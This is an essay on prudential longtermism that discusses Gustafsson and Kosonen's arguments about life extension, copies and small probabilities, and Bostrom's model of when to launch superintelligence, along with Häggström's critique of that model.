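Gustafsson and Kosonen find these assumptions about survival and copies plausible, but few people could be certain of all of them. They propose treating this uncertainty like uncertainty about technology, by giving each theory a probability and maximising expected prudential value. They concede that this is difficult because the Total and Average Views have no common unit. If a year of ordinary, unbranched life counts equally on both, then even a 1% credence in the Total View can determine which choice has the highest expected value when there are billions of copies.

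A person could instead act on the theory they find most credible, and anyone who favours the Average View could then ignore the number of copies. Gustafsson once defended such a rule. He and Kosonen now reject it because, in some cases where people can predict their own future moral progress, following it lowers expected value according to every theory those people take seriously.

Suppose someone has a one-in-a-million chance of living 10<sup>12</sup> years through copies, after weighting those years for continuity. That gives them an expected million years, 20,000 times the 50 years that a 30-year-old can otherwise expect. If those years all fall in the far future, the strong form holds even though the person will almost certainly get none of them.

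Many people regard this kind of reasoning as fanatical. It implies that the person should turn down a guaranteed 1,000 years of good life to keep the one-in-a-million chance. Thornley describes a moral counterpart, in which humans split every 70 years and could have 10<sup>17</sup> wonderful life-branches ahead of them. A view that counts all the branches and maximises expected value would require everyone now alive to accept a life barely worth living in order to make that future slightly more likely. An increase of eight in a hundred million would be enough. (Thornley has eight in ten million, but eight billion lives divided by 10<sup>17</sup> is a tenth of that.)

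Gustafsson and Kosonen reply that people who depart from expected utility theory are open to money pumps, which are series of trades that each look acceptable but together leave the person worse off than if they had never traded. This is a reason to maximise the expected value of some quantity, but that quantity need not be years of life. A person can follow expected utility theory and still think that the value of extra life has a ceiling. If the best possible future is worth 1,000 ordinary lives, a one-in-a-million chance of it is worth a thousandth of an ordinary life. The money-pump reply therefore works only if prudential value keeps growing with the number of years and copies.

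Another response is to ignore very small probabilities. Kosonen has argued that longtermism holds even if we ignore them, but her arguments concern humanity as a whole and do much less to support longtermism for one person. According to *Summary*, a forum post about her paper, proposed cut-offs include Buffon's one in 10,000, based on the chance that a 56-year-old will die on a given day, and Condorcet's one in 144,768. A one-in-a-million chance of many copies falls below both.

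Kosonen objects that such cut-offs are arbitrary, because we can move most risks above or below the line by describing them more broadly or narrowly. This objection applies to prudence too. She also argues that a rule ignoring only the very best and very worst outcomes would not exclude human extinction, since better and worse outcomes are both likely enough. But for an individual, a trillion years of copies is about as good as outcomes get, so this rule would exclude the case that the strong form depends on.

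An individual also can't rely on her point that the future is large enough without exotic technology. By her calculation, spending on AI safety saves more expected lives than giving the same money to a malaria charity if humanity lasts at least another 265 years. But those lives are other people's, and without exotic technology one person's future lasts only a few decades.

Her remaining argument is that we should consider what many people's efforts could achieve together, as when many unreliable defences would almost certainly stop an asteroid. A commenter on *Summary* asks why anyone should care about this collective probability rather than the difference their own options make. The doubt is even stronger for self-interest. Other people's efforts may improve my chances of being copied, but adding their chances to mine does not. However, discounting small probabilities is no threat to someone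 who thinks copying has a 1% chance of working for them.

### The Prudential Doomsday Argument

Another worry is that being young is evidence against having an enormous future. Gustafsson and Kosonen discuss this in a long footnote as the Prudential Doomsday Argument. The original Doomsday Argument is that we should regard ourselves as a random sample of everyone who will ever live, so our early position in history would be surprising if humanity had a vast future. The prudential version applies the same reasoning to the moments of a single life.

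Suppose you are 30 and think you are equally likely to live for 100 years or 1,000,000. If your present moment is a random draw from your life, the chance of being 30 now is one in 100 if your life is short and one in a million if it is long. Your age is therefore evidence for the short life by 10,000 to one, and the probability of the long life falls from a half to 1 in 10,001.

The long life originally contributed 500,000 years to your life expectancy. It now contributes about 100, no more than the short one. Other numbers would give a similar result, because the penalty grows in proportion to the length of the life. With the same correction, and a life of 100 years as the alternative, a one-in-a-million chance of 10<sup>12</sup> years would contribute less than an hour. The argument also applies to copies, provided you can tell that you are not already a simulation.

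Gustafsson and Kosonen find the usual defences weak. Bostrom would include everyone's moments in the sample, not only your own. Long lives contain more moments, which cancels the adjustment for finding yourself at an early one. But his reply assumes we already know the average lifespan of the people in the sample, and we do not if we are still unsure whether extreme life extension is possible.

The other standard defence is that your existence is evidence for hypotheses on which there are many observers. To answer the prudential argument, it would have to favour hypotheses on which there are many observer-*moments*. That would not favour long lives, because many short ones could contain just as many moments.

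Gustafsson and Kosonen stop there, but one could reply more directly by denying that your present moment is a random draw. Everyone who lives for a million years spends one year being 30, and anyone who treated their present moment as a random draw during that year would reach the wrong conclusion. But the same could be said of early humans in a long history, and philosophers still disagree about whether this refutes the original argument. If the sampling assumption is sound, making the possible future longer or adding more copies cannot rescue the strong form.

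## What would prudential longtermism recommend doing now?

To get from what is at stake for particular people to what anyone ought to do, one also needs a moral theory or a theory of self-interest. Gustafsson and Kosonen discuss four theories that might support longtermism if the right people have a large enough stake in the far future:

- On a theory that tells each of us to do what is best for ourselves, prudential longtermism must hold for the person who is acting.
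- Common-sense morality gives priority to family and friends, so it must hold for enough of them.
- Some person-affecting views tell us to minimise the strongest complaint that anyone could have against our choice. Gustafsson and Kosonen expect the strongest complaints to come from people with a stake in the far future. One such person might be enough, because these views compare complaints one at a time and never add them up.
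- Person-affecting utilitarians add up the well-being of existing people, so it must hold for enough of those people.

For the utilitarian, "enough" people may be very few. Suppose the far future is worth 10,000 times as much as the next century to one person in 10,000, and nothing to anyone else. The two periods then contribute about equally to total value. But if the far future is worth only slightly more than the next century to the people with a stake in it, nearly everyone must have a stake for the two periods to contribute equally.

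Gustafsson and Kosonen note that extreme life extension is much less plausible for animals than for humans. Their argument therefore does less to make a moral theory longtermist if animals' interests normally dominate its calculations, although the human interests at stake might be large enough to outweigh them.

### Priorities, and how much one person can do about them

Gustafsson and Kosonen think that avoiding an early death becomes more urgent, because death is bad largely because of the life a person could otherwise have expected, and that life now includes a chance of many more centuries. They would also put more money into life extension, so that some of us might still be alive in the long run. Reducing existential risk remains a priority, as it is for total utilitarians, because nobody can live for thousands of years if civilisation ends.

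Unlike total utilitarians, prudential longtermists would hurry the development of technologies that might extend life. They would also accept greater existential risk from AI than ordinary longtermists would, since fast progress in AI plausibly makes life extension more likely to arrive in time. Gustafsson and Kosonen make this point about AI in parentheses and do not say how much more risk they have in mind.

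A person can have a lot at stake in anti-ageing research without being able to do much to advance it. Suppose that an extra £1 billion of research would raise everyone's chance of benefiting from anti-ageing by one percentage point, and that every pound helps equally. A gift of £1,000 then raises the donor's own chance by one in 100 million. If success means 700 extra years, the gift adds about four minutes to the donor's life expectancy. It also adds four minutes for each of the other eight billion people alive, or about 56,000 years in total. The same gift could therefore be foolish for an egoist but excellent for a person-affecting utilitarian.

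Copies of the donor could change the egoist's answer. If success meant ten billion years of life spread over many copies, the gift would be worth 100 years to the donor. But this holds only on the Prudential Total View, and only if tiny probabilities of vast benefits should guide our choices.

Looking after one's health does far more for the egoist. Suppose a smoker thinks anti-ageing has a 10% chance of working for them if they live to see it. If giving up smoking makes them five percentage points more likely to live that long, it adds three and a half years to their life expectancy through anti-ageing alone (0.1 × 0.05 × 700 years). They already had good reasons to give up, though.

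### Why not wait and see?

Yarrow Bouchard has argued that prudential longtermism has no practical implications, because anyone who accepts it can put off acting on it (the essay is listed under 6 November 2025 on *‘Essays on Longtermism’ Competition* (2025), an EA Forum page that collects responses to the book). Bouchard argues that people will find out within an ordinary lifetime whether they are going to live much longer than usual, and can start planning for later centuries then. Waiting does little harm, whereas someone who lives now as if they had a thousand years may waste part of the only life they get. Bouchard doubts that even a guarantee of 1,000 years would make much difference, because it is hard to see what a person could do today to secure a benefit 900 years from now, apart from avoiding death and irreversible injury.

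Bouchard does not regard funding life extension as an exception. Someone with less than a century left who wants more years is, at the margin, trying to change what happens within the next 100 years. They will presumably want more years after that too, but people have always planned in this rolling way. Grandparents, for example, try to leave their grandchildren able to provide for grandchildren of their own.

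Procrastination works for decisions that can be made later, but a person who dies five years before a treatment arrives can no longer change their plans. Medical research has to succeed while the people it would help are still alive, and people who want cryonics have to arrange it before they die. Bouchard already makes an exception for death and irreversible injury, and most of Gustafsson and Kosonen's priorities fall under that exception.

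The point about planning at the margin also leaves out the fact that a donation to anti-ageing research would slightly raise the chance of a life of about 770 years, nearly nine-tenths of which would come after the first century. Prudential longtermism is about when the effects of an act occur, so an act can count even if a person has to perform it now.

Bouchard replies to this kind of argument with an example about food. A month's food keeps someone alive for a month, but without it they would lose all their remaining decades. If we count all those decades as a benefit of the food, then most of what young people do to stay alive is already for the sake of a future that is distant by the standards of a human life. Bouchard allows that Weak Prudential Longtermism may be true in this sense, but does not find it novel or useful.

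I think this part of the objection is largely right. Prudential longtermism mostly strengthens people's existing reasons to stay healthy, support medical research and avoid extinction. Its recommendations would be new if it changed how much of one good people should give up for another, and the obvious candidate is the trade-off between speed and safety.

### What a year's delay costs

Suppose that a new technology will either give everyone a very long life or kill everyone, and that the risk of catastrophe is 20% if we launch it now. We could instead spend a year making it safer, but each of us has a 2.5% chance of dying during that year. Launching now gives a person an 80% chance of the long life. If we wait, their chance is 97.5% of the chance that the later launch is safe, so waiting is better for them only if the risk falls below about 18%. The table shows how far the risk must fall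 for other starting risks and other people, ignoring the small value of the year itself.

| Risk of catastrophe now | Fall needed if the chance of dying this year is 0.8% | If it is 2.5% | If it is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.8 points | 2.4 points | waiting never pays |
| 20% | 0.6 points | 2.1 points | 8.9 points |
| 50% | 0.4 points | 1.3 points | 5.6 points |

In the central case, cutting the risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of about six months. Bostrom estimated in 2003 that a total utilitarian should accept a delay of more than ten million years for the same reduction.

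### Bostrom's model of superintelligence

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026), a working paper, applies this kind of reasoning to AI that could rapidly advance medicine. It does not cite Gustafsson and Kosonen. Bostrom considers only people who already exist, and sets uploading aside because his argument does not need it.

He begins with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. Without it, he supposes, people have 40 years left on average. If it works, medicine keeps everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the probability that it kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

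(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below 97%. If success added only 20 years, the break-even risk would still be 33%, so a person doesn't need a stake in the far future for a large gamble to raise their life expectancy. On the other hand, the 97% assumes that a successful launch is sure to deliver the long life. If the chance of that were 1%, and people otherwise kept their 40 years, the break-even risk would be about 25%.

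Launching now or never is a crude choice, so Bostrom next lets the risk decline as safety research advances. People die at a constant 2.5% a year until the launch. The tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* give these results when safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year:

| Risk if launched now | Best delay | Best delay if people discount future years at 3% a year |
|---|---|---|
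| 5% | none | none |
| 20% | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years |
| 80% | 13.8 years | 15.8 years |

A longer prize barely affects these delays. If success brought a million years instead of 1,400, the best delay at 20% would fall only from eight months to five. Someone who dies while waiting loses the same prize as someone who dies in a catastrophe, so its size nearly cancels out. The enormous numbers in the case for Strong Prudential Longtermism therefore have little bearing on when to launch. The chance that success delivers the prize can matter much more. If success had only a 1% chance of bringing the 1,400 years, the best delay would be about 13 years.

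The results also depend heavily on the 2.5% yearly risk of death. Bostrom gets this figure by assuming that people have an average of 40 years left and face the same risk every year, but real death rates rise with age. He notes that 170,000 people die every day, which is about 62 million a year, or less than 0.8% of the world's population. With 0.8% in his formula, the eight-month delay becomes almost 11 years. The correct answer would be somewhat shorter, since death rates would rise as today's population aged, but still far longer than eight months.

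Discounting lengthens the delay because it shrinks the value of the later centuries but barely affects that of the next few decades. At 3% a year, the break-even risk for launching now rather than never falls from 97% to about 44%. Few prudential longtermists will discount their own future just because it is distant, but on Gustafsson and Kosonen's account, forgetting has the same effect. If a person keeps 99% of their psychology each year, their break-even risk is about 69%.

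Discounting can also favour an earlier launch if life afterwards would be much better, because impatient people want the improvement soon. When Bostrom assumes that life after launch would be twice as good, the 2.6-year delay disappears. He then allows for risk aversion, since most people would refuse a coin toss between doubling their remaining life and dying at once. With moderate risk aversion, the best delay is 1.1 years.

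Bostrom's more detailed models assume that safety work goes fastest just after a sufficiently capable system exists, when researchers can test the system itself. In one scenario, that system is five years away, and a starting risk of 20% falls by 5% a year until then. The best policy is to pause for about nine months before deployment. If people can also speed up the earlier stage, they should reach the capable system as soon as possible and then spend 1.3 years making it safer, a policy Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

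A breakthrough in anti-ageing could justify a much longer wait. If we became confident that the rate of age-related decline would drop by 90% within five years, waiting 50 years would carry about the same risk of death as waiting less than ten years does today. Critics of Bostrom's paper complained that he never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is without superintelligence, although much depends on it. He agreed that progress in longevity medicine or cryonics would be a good way to lengthen the best timeline for existing people, but said that technical progress in longevity medicine had so far been slow.

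This complicates Gustafsson and Kosonen's advice both to fund life extension and to tolerate more risk from AI. If the funding works, a person has less reason to tolerate the risk. Someone who expects anti-ageing treatments within 20 years even without superintelligence should want AI developers to be much more careful than someone who expects no such treatments without it.

### Whose gamble is it?

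The best time to launch also differs from person to person. As Bostrom points out, the old, the sick and the poor generally have less to lose from an early launch and more to gain, so giving priority to the worst off would make the best launch date earlier. But someone with a 0.13% chance of dying this year, like the average 30-year-old American, should wait a year even if that reduces a 20% risk from the launch by only slightly more than a tenth of a percentage point.

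The mathematician Olle Häggström doubts that people's interests in this narrow sense should settle the matter. In *Full speed ahead!*, he objects that Bostrom leaves out both future generations and existing people's preferences about them. Häggström cares what happens to humanity after his death, but Bostrom's model does not include this concern. He also expects that most people, if asked, would reject even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse for the chance to live to 1,000. He does not favour the kind of paternalism that would tell them they misunderstand their own interests.

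He also wants consent. He thinks requiring it from everyone on Earth may be too much to ask, since that would amount to a ban, but he considers a solid majority of the world's population a reasonable minimum. Bostrom's comparison with risky surgery is weakest here, because a patient decides about their own operation, while a launch would affect everyone, including healthy young people who would do better to wait. When a commenter raised a similar point, Bostrom answered that one can analyse a trade-off without deciding who should make the choice, and that the actual process would probably not be the most legitimate one anyway.

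Other critics objected that the model counts no outcome as worse than death. If a few people used AI to dominate everyone else, a very long life could be miserable. If a launch had an even chance of bringing 1,400 good years or 1,400 equally bad ones, the two would cancel out, and an ordinary 40 years would be better. The same problem arises for copies on the Prudential Total View.

Another commenter cited a footnote in which Bostrom allows the probability of catastrophe to stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. On that reading, the simplest model also favours killing 97% of people to give the other 3% a life of 1,400 years, because this raises the average life from 40 years to 42. Most people would find this monstrous, but anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should prefer it to a 97% chance that everyone dies, because the survivors could carry on the species.

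Bostrom replied that the 97% figure shows only when life expectancy rises, not how much risk is acceptable, and that his later models include some of what the simplest one leaves out. He also suggested that killing a random part of the population may differ morally from allowing a technology to proceed, even if the expected number of deaths is the same. These are fair defences of his model, but anyone who simply maximises the total well-being of existing people cannot appeal to that moral distinction.

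The view that we should minimise the strongest complaint has an even worse problem. Suppose killing everyone else, each with 40 years left, would give one person a million more years of life. That person's complaint about being refused would be stronger than any individual's complaint about being killed. Defenders of the view would need to add something, such as a right not to be killed, before they followed Gustafsson and Kosonen in using it to support longtermism.

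Bostrom also said that he would not endorse the person-affecting stance as the whole truth. He regards it as one possible component of a more complex view, or as one faction in a "moral parliament" whose members represent different theories. He states in the paper that the analysis alone does not support any particular policy. Häggström calls the paper's explicit restriction to existing people a "deniability clause" and thinks Bostrom should take responsibility for publishing this part of the analysis first.

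How much this part would influence the fuller view depends on how one combines the components. If 10<sup>14</sup> future people live for 70 years each, they will have about 600 times as many years in total as everyone now alive would have with 1,400 each. Someone who added the two totals together, giving each future person's year 1% of the weight of an existing person's, would still put most of the weight on future people. They would therefore delay a launch much longer to make it safe than existing people would for their own sake.
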